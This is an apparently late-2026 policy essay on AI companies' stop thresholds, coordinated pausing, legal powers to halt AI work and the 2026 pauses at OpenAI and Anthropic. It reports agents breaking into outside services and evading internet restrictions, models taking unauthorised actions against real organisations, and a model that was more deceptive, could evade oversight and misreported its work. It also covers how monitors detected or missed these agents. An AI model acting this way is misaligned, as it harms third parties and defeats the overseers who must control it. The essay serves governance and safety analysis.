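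Anthropic made its main change before its models reached the higher levels, which is better than making it in the middle of a crisis, but one part came uncomfortably late. The old policy had a lower threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic relied on its small staff survey to conclude that its newest model had not reached this threshold. The same month, it dropped the threshold and kept only the higher one.

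The law doesn't prevent this kind of change. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes a major change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own rule, but the company can avoid this by changing the rule first. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal obligations, so the promises in its better-known policy may be less legally binding than readers assume.

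Developers could make thresholds harder to weaken. They could delay any weakening by six months and never apply it to a model already in training. They could also require approval from an outside body, or at least from directors who don't answer to the chief executive. Changes that tighten a threshold could take effect immediately. A company could still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't weaken a threshold just as a model reached it.

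The more a company stands to lose by following a stop rule, the more protection the rule needs against being abolished or reinterpreted. OpenAI loses a few hours of training when it follows its 30-minute rule, so it has little reason to abolish it. A company that keeps a pledge to stop building better models for as long as necessary could lose its whole business, and its managers will be under enormous pressure to reinterpret the pledge. Someone outside the company must therefore have the power to order a halt of that size, because the company's own promise is not enough.

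## Decide whether to stop when competitors carry on

No outside body can yet order all the leading AI companies to stop, so a developer that reaches its stop threshold has to consider what its competitors will do. Stopping lowers the risk from its own project but may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

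### When pausing alone lowers the total risk

Suppose, for illustration, that two developers are racing to build a system so powerful that whoever gets there first settles the outcome for everyone. One has a 60% chance of arriving first, and its system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Its rival's system would have a 20% chance. The total risk is:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

A pause would cut the first developer's own risk to 8%, but the rival would gain ground. If the developer's chance of arriving first after the pause is *q*, the total risk is 8% × *q* + 20% × (1 − *q*), which is below 14% when *q* is above 50%. At 55% the total risk would be 13.4%, so the pause would help, but at 45% it would be 14.6%, and the pause would do more harm than good.

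More generally, suppose a pause cuts the developer's own risk from *r* to *r*′, while a more dangerous rival's risk stays at *s*. If the developer's chance of arriving first was *q*₀ before the pause, the pause helps if the chance afterwards is greater than:

*q*₀ × (*s* − *r*) / (*s* − *r*′)

How long a pause the developer can justify depends on its lead. Suppose it estimates that it is six to seven weeks ahead, with a standard deviation of six months. It then has about a 60% chance of arriving first. A six-week pause would reduce that chance to about 51%, so it would still be just worthwhile. A three-month pause would reduce it to about 40%, and the developer would have to halve its own risk, to 5%, to break even.

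How much ground the developer can lose by pausing also depends on the rival's risk. If that risk were 50%, the developer would have to keep at least a 57% chance of arriving first, so it could pause only very briefly. If it were 10%, the same as the developer's own initial risk, the pause would help as long as the developer kept any chance of arriving first.

### How the rival responds

So far we have assumed that the rival doesn't react to a pause. The table shows what happens if it does. Without any pause, the total risk is 14%.

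| What the rival does (illustration) | Rival's risk | Developer's chance of arriving first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 20% | 45% | 14.6% |
| Carries on but copies the developer's safeguards | 16% | 45% | 12.4% |
| Pauses too, without better safeguards | 20% | 60% | 12.8% |
| Pauses too and improves its safeguards | 16% | 60% | 11.2% |
| Speeds up and cuts corners | 24% | 45% | 16.8% |

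In this example, a rival copying the developer's safeguards helps slightly more than the rival pausing too. Once the rival's risk falls to 16%, the developer needs only a 25% chance of arriving first for its pause to be worthwhile. A developer that pauses should therefore publish the safeguards it develops in a form that competitors can easily adopt. But if the rival speeds up and takes fewer precautions, the pause does more harm than good, even if it doesn't reduce the developer's chance of arriving first.

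The table also shows why the prisoner's dilemma applies only partly. Suppose both sides have agreed to pause and the developer secretly carries on. Its chance of arriving first might rise to 75%, but the total risk would also rise, from 11.2% to 11.5%. A developer that cared only about avoiding disaster would therefore have no reason to cheat and would need only to know that its rival had really stopped. The profits from arriving first are a reason to cheat, however, and only a penalty would deter a developer that wanted them. Companies want both to avoid disaster and to make those profits, so a common pause probably needs inspections as well as penalties.

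### Doubts about the case for carrying on

Each developer may believe it is the more careful one. If both put their own risk at 10% and the other's at 20%, both may conclude that pausing alone is dangerous, but at least one of them is wrong about the risks. They have little evidence about each other. When asked in November 2026 whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Sam Altman replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. A developer that can't see its rival's safeguards has no good reason to assume they are worse than its own. If it assumes they are equally good, pausing alone lowers the total risk.

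The argument also assumes that the first system to arrive determines the outcome, but many dangers don't depend on which system is first. If both systems will exist and each can cause its own disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 28% without a pause and 26.4% with one. The break-ins of 2026 were of this kind. OpenAI's models would have done the same damage to Hugging Face whether OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic or behind it. A developer therefore can't justify weak security or an insecure test by pointing to its competitors.

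In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives another reason to stay in front. He argues that a leading company can move others towards safer practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices decided their choice, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice.

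If this works, a lead makes the rival less dangerous as well as less likely to win. But Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still have some of this influence from behind. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic draws others into both races, and that running them together is a bad trade if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. The argument is therefore a better reason to stay near the front than to refuse ever to fall back.

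### Anthropic's rules for three cases

Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause and replaced part of it with commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which are meant to be those that reach the company's threshold for automated research.

| Case | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
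| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it for the same effort or less | To try hard to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

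The first promise is a small commitment for Anthropic because it lapses once a competitor catches up, much as the developer in the illustration can pause only for as long as its lead allows. The second promise is a larger commitment, but it no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor is careless or secretive.

The cases leave out the situation a developer is most likely to face, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, although it says it would strongly consider doing so. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies. These gaps already matter because Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the research threshold.

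Anthropic could make a conditional offer to pause. It could say what evidence about its competitors would persuade it to pause, and let them inspect the same kind of evidence about itself. The offer would give a rival that is also worried a way to stop without falling behind, and Anthropic would lose nothing if nobody accepted.

### Google's releases in November

Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic meanwhile held back pretraining of its next model from November to January.

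Google was evidently still releasing models quickly, and it is close enough to Anthropic that Anthropic would find it hard to claim the clear lead its first case requires. But the releases don't show that Google took advantage of the delay. Given how long pretraining takes, Google had almost certainly begun training these models before the delay started, and Anthropic didn't announce the delay until 30 November. Anthropic also released a new model on 9 November.

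It would be better evidence if Google decided to bring forward its next large training run, or if Anthropic lost customers in the spring because its next model was late. Even then, we could learn only a little from one six-week delay about how competitors would respond to a year-long pause.

### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed a way for developers to stop together. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. The developers then study the dangerous capability, put safeguards in place, and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

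Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily and face public pressure if they don't. In another, they sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions. In a third, they all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

The scheme makes it easier for a developer to admit that its model is dangerous, because its competitors stop too. It also causes more needless halts. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year. If every alarm stops all five, the chance of at least one needless halt that year is 41%. The group would therefore need a quick way for outsiders to check an alarm, or a less disruptive first response, such as extra monitoring.

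Competition law is another obstacle, because rival companies that agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust rules, even if they do it for safety. In September 2026, Altman argued that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before they begin, and mentioned independent auditors as one idea, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Each company can hire auditors on its own, but a joint promise to delay the next generation of models is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

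### The July letter and Amodei's first plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among those who signed. It had 1,324 signatories by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August.

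Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the letter in full. The signatories warned that automated research could speed up AI development so much that no one could understand or control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse the letter. A month earlier, OpenAI had called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

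In September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down now. Amodei says a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for this research.

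The plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to what employees have, so they can check whether the companies keep their promises. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where antitrust law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

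The evaluators matter most for a common pause because they can tell each company what the others are doing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed first-phase agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers.

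OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. A four-month project is also a poor way to verify a pause, since a company could resume once the evaluators have left.

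### Amodei's five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei proposed putting these ideas into law. His proposal is an early outline and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

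A fourth principle would limit how fast AI can improve itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, with an exception for safety work, and that a qualified agency could extend it. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

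The wait would be the same length for every company the law covered, so none of them would lose much ground to another. Anthropic is testing a wait on its own, and it is only 14 days partly because competitors have no such rule. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer because the waits add up over successive models. These are median results with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

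The fifth principle would let an agency block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no values for these thresholds. Lifland expects disputes over whether a particular model is too risky, because the science of assessing risk is so immature, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can judge an argument about safety, but a cap would slow harmless and dangerous research alike.

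Mowshowitz raises the more practical worry that a company could write risk assessments to satisfy the wording of the law while ignoring its purpose. An agency could reduce this problem by choosing the auditors itself and rejecting weak assessments, but it would need enough expert staff to argue with the companies.

### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Society could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models do.

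Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability largely by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of a text. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, although they are useful to competitors. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed that developers promise not to cross shared limits until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

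A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before a model is ready for other tests. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Much recent progress has come from such techniques, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a far more capable system. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders can't check.

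The larger difference from Amodei's plan is who decides. Altman and Brockman want shared standards, but they don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Their proposal could work between companies that mainly fear disaster and need reassurance about one another, but it has no way to stop a company that cares more about winning.

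### Who can order a stop by law

The European Commission has the clearest power. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026.

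These powers concern models on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has no clear authority to halt a training run in California or to stop a company from using a model only internally. The Commission could reduce the rewards of a reckless launch by closing off a large market, but it couldn't prevent an accident during training.

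California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives no one the power to order a halt. It requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is negligible for a company that has just raised $81 billion. The state can also sue under other laws. On 16 November, it sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to contain experimental systems, which OpenAI disputes. A lawsuit may eventually change a company's behaviour, but it is usually much too slow to stop a dangerous training run.

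The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further, prohibiting developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety plans and quick reports of incidents. The state can fine companies under the law but can't use it to order them to stop.

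The limits of these laws may explain why, in September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three of the state AI safety laws urged the companies to slow down together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated action by the companies probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The federal government has restricted models without a law designed for the purpose. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #167* that in May 2026 the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more customers access to its Mythos model, and he doubts that this was legal. Nolan reports that export controls later led to a several-week suspension of two Anthropic models, and that officials delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government can evidently act quickly, but developers can't plan for restrictions that have no published threshold, and officials could use them to punish a company they dislike.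 Amodei's outline would require a defined procedure for such decisions.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI would be a priority for the next Congress.

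### Catch-up after a pause

One objection to any pause is that AI may catch up afterwards, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay, while smaller research projects continue, will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this may be a slight underestimate.

Catching up after a pause could also involve the dangerous leap that Bostrom warned of. Suppose the computing power available for training triples each year. After a one-year pause, a developer could triple the computing power it uses in a single step, instead of taking several smaller steps and testing the model after each one.

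The objection that capability will catch up after a pause is strong if the pause halts only the largest training runs and ends without conditions, but weaker if the pause also slows research or is followed by a limit on the size of each new step. Even if capability caught up completely, the developer would keep any safeguards it had built in the meantime, though these are worth having only if it moves people and computing power to safety work during the pause.

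### Advantage to China

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. In the November essay, he wrote that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, Freedom Bunker reports. If so, American companies acting alone could slow down by less than a year in total before losing the lead. A waiting period that delays them by a few months might fit within that limit, but a pause of several years would not.

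Lifland has a similar view of the lead but argues that no national slowdown can be long enough if researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail, American developers should resume, but go as slowly as they can without losing. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that the United States has other ways of holding China back.

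Amodei proposes combining pacing with tighter controls on the chips that China can buy or rent. Chip controls may lengthen the lead and so give American companies more time, but they also make China less willing to cooperate. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Chinese critics called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump also rejected a slowdown. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but would not let either side verify that the other has stopped.

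The objection also assumes that a Chinese developer would carry on at full speed and be more dangerous. Both assumptions may be true, but they need evidence. If China's fastest route to the frontier is to copy American models, slowing American development would slow China too, and protecting model weights better would do more to keep the American lead than training faster.

### Rules that favour incumbents

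Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that companies able to pay for large legal teams would write the safety rules and use them to shut out competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

The first complaint is weaker than it looks for most start-ups, because Amodei would exempt companies that are far from the frontier. A waiting period would also delay the companies with the best models most, which would help others catch up. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the full cost of audits and evaluators with less money than established companies, whose methods would probably have become the standard. A government could reduce the newcomer's costs by funding the audits through a levy based on revenue.

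The complaint about officials is harder to answer, because a regulator that can block a model can also favour a friendly company or give in to political pressure. Published reasons, time limits and a right of appeal would help, though a company shouldn't be allowed to continue a dangerous activity while its appeal is pending. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Liability would give companies a reason to be careful even when the regulator is careless.

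### The case for a ban

Other critics think slowing down is far too little. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and argues that the only safe choice is to stop the car. To him, Amodei's September essay seemed to propose slowing to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised that figure to 85.

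Several politicians agree. Congressman Ro Khanna responded to the September essay by calling for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Casar responded similarly to the November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Public figures such as the actor Stephen Fry had already backed an open letter against superintelligence in October 2025, and Fry called superintelligence an unnecessary goal that would produce a power nobody could understand or control (Fortune, 2025).

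The disagreement with Amodei is largely about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If a year or two of extra work is enough, pacing could prevent most of the danger. If it will take decades, or nobody knows, a delay of a few months only postpones the disaster. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes it can now or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. A stop threshold for that belief would make the promise much more useful.

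A ban would still have to bind the competitors. In the illustration at the start of this section, a ban that stopped only the careful developer would leave the rival certain to arrive first and raise the total risk from 14% to 20%, while a ban that both obeyed would remove the risk from this race. Lawmakers would also have to define what they were banning, and Reason's complaint that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw some existing AI shows how hard that is. Governments will need inspectors who can tell what companies are training whether they choose a ban or a slower pace, so it makes sense to build that ability before they decide.

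## Carry out the stop, then resume or abandon

A developer that stops, whether alone, with its competitors or on a government's orders, has to decide what to halt, for how long and under what conditions to restart. OpenAI and Anthropic faced these choices repeatedly in 2026 and handled them quite differently.

### Choose what to restrict

A full shutdown is only one option. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of restriction that a developer can place on a released model, as long as the developer still controls the weights. Each has a rough equivalent for a model still in training or internal deployment.

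| What the developer restricts | Released model | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block suspected abusers, or admit only approved customers | Admit only named staff |
| Amount of use | Cap the number of requests per hour | Run fewer agents at once |
| Abilities | Filter dangerous outputs, or shorten the text the model can take in | Remove internet access or the ability to run code |
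| Purposes | Forbid high-stakes uses, or offer only narrow versions | Keep the model out of AI research |
| Everything | Withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it | End the run and lock away or delete the weights |

A developer can combine these. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional cases, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and political groups then use the model's agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, and lifts it months later, after identifying the culprits. A limit like this does little harm if it proves unnecessary, so a developer can impose it on much weaker evidence than a shutdown would require.

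Partial restrictions fail when the developer can't tell which users or abilities are dangerous. In another fictional case, attackers have become skilled enough to hack approved customers' accounts, so the company has to shut everyone out. A rollback may not help either, because the earlier version may have the same fault. In a third case, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power, and its developer won't restore any earlier model until it has checked them all for the same behaviour.

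Developers have to plan for a shutdown before they release a model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that they agree with safety-critical customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or people. They also advise developers to exclude emergency withdrawals from any contract that guarantees a minimum level of service. Otherwise, a developer could owe more compensation each day the model is offline and feel pressure to restore it while it is still dangerous.

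### Decide what keeps running

Halting everything could stop the work needed to restart. Safety researchers may need the suspect model to find out what went wrong, and withdrawing a product that doesn't have the fault doesn't help customers. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its customer products running and moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first. It also tested whether the safeguards on those products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and concluded that they would have.

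Safety research that is exempt from the stop should still have to meet the same security rules as everything else, because it can itself be dangerous. Several of the year's incidents happened during tests of how well models could hack.

The exemption can also grow. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and research that makes models more capable. The line is often unclear, because teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A developer could reduce this problem by naming the exempt projects before a pause begins and having someone outside the research teams approve any additions.

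### The stops of 2026

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Internal runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks for reinforcement learning, but until 28 August for the largest run | New security and monitoring in place |
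| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra might have critical cyber capability | Work with Astra that fell short of stricter security | Varied by activity; the first customers got the model after 27 days | Each activity meets the stricter controls |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests | Cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some training | For the training still on hold, manual review and better monitoring |
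| OpenAI, late September | An agent got round its internet restrictions | All training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Open-ended | Gap closed and further security tests completed |
| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra failed internal standards of behaviour | Its planned October release | Permanent | None |
| Anthropic, November | No particular incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | January, or later if safety work falls short |
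| Anthropic, November | Weak safeguards against misuse | General release of some new frontier models | Open-ended | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, from November | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to make later ones more capable | 14 days | The 14 days are over |

### OpenAI's halt after the break-in

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part. Fortune's 2026 article on Astra reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened and has since deactivated one of the models involved, which it had never released. Experts estimated that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

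OpenAI first halted any use of its frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

This order was sensible. OpenAI halted the most work at the start, when it knew the least, and narrowed the halt as it learned more. It also restarted small training runs before the largest one, so it could check the new safeguards where a failure would probably do less harm.

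### Astra, from finding to release

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 7 August, a significant number of activities with the model were still on hold.

By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence of the danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, and the first customers got access two days later.

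OpenAI's framework allows a release at this level if the safeguards are adequate, so the safety of this release depended on them. Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in a test set designed to trick it into harmful hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one attempt in 12, so OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors, and limits who can use the model for advanced security work.

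OpenAI also built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task, as its agents had done in July. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but developers are most likely to fix the failure they have just seen, and a model may recognise a test based on it. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, OpenAI had warned that Astra could sometimes evade human oversight.

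### Anthropic's pause in the summer

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause on 1 September. It had stopped cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside parties, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

The three intrusions that Anthropic found in July were one reason. The other was a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, the institute counted a total of 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's Sol. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

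Anthropic could partly blame a configuration mistake for the July intrusions, but in the institute's test, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Nolan, Anthropic found that the model had kept reasoning as if it were in a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was not. Better network settings can't correct that kind of reasoning, so pausing training as well as testing made sense.

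Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause. Some high-risk training remained on hold until staff had reviewed it by hand and updated the monitoring, according to a summary in AInauten's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended. Outsiders therefore had no chance to question either company's restart conditions in time to affect the decision.

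### OpenAI's second halt and the cancelled release

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

The questions did no harm, but OpenAI had argued that the training was safe on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped that run and later paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly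 on American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

A failed assumption is a good reason to stop even if nobody has been hurt, because it removes the grounds for believing that the work is safe. Other developers could use it as a stop threshold by listing the assumptions behind each safety argument before training, and halting the work that depends on an assumption as soon as it proves false.

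Two days after the halt, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks, but it fell short of the company's standards for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. It was also more deceptive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. OpenAI gave no new release date.

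OpenAI released a model with dangerous abilities in early September and cancelled a worse-behaved one at the end of the month. These decisions are consistent if the safeguards work mainly by setting limits and relying on the model to stay within them. The cancellation was also relatively easy because no customer depended on the cancelled model.

### Anthropic's delay in the winter

Anthropic then delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to the television station WPXI. No particular incident prompted this stop.

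Anthropic's changes to its staffing, computing and training matter more than the length of the delay. Mynavi News reports that in the preceding months the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and that it is moving more than 100 others. It has also begun to train and run its most sensitive models on tightly restricted computing clusters, and is revising its training data and tasks.

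Anthropic is also holding back new frontier models from general release, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it is doing so because its safeguards against misuse aren't yet strong enough. The hold evidently doesn't cover every recent model, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Earlier in the year, Anthropic also held back its first Mythos model, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

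The last measure is the 14-day wait that Anthropic is testing before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it will decide when the safety work is finished. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, does give outsiders some evidence. It had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have led to legal trouble. But the prospectus can't show whether the safety work succeeded. Anthropic could ask an outside evaluator to confirm both the restart date and the condition of the safeguards on that date.

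### What the pauses achieved

OpenAI now detects at least some problems much sooner. It learned of the July break-in after a week. In September, its monitors issued an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and an employee began investigating three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

Stopping the run took much longer than detecting the problem. The run should have halted automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, bringing the total lag to a little under three hours. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule only a month earlier, so it had improved its detection more than its response. A developer should therefore time a practice shutdown before restarting a run.

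Even the 15-minute figure may be too favorable, because it comes from a case the monitors caught. When OpenAI searched its records, it found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way. The monitors had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases.

The new safeguards may also take up more computing power than the pauses did. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If, for example, half of a lab's computing power goes to running monitored models, monitoring takes another 10% of the lab's total, which is as much as the whole lab uses in about five weeks. A company under pressure could cut back on monitoring without announcing it, so the share of computing power it uses for monitoring is worth publishing.

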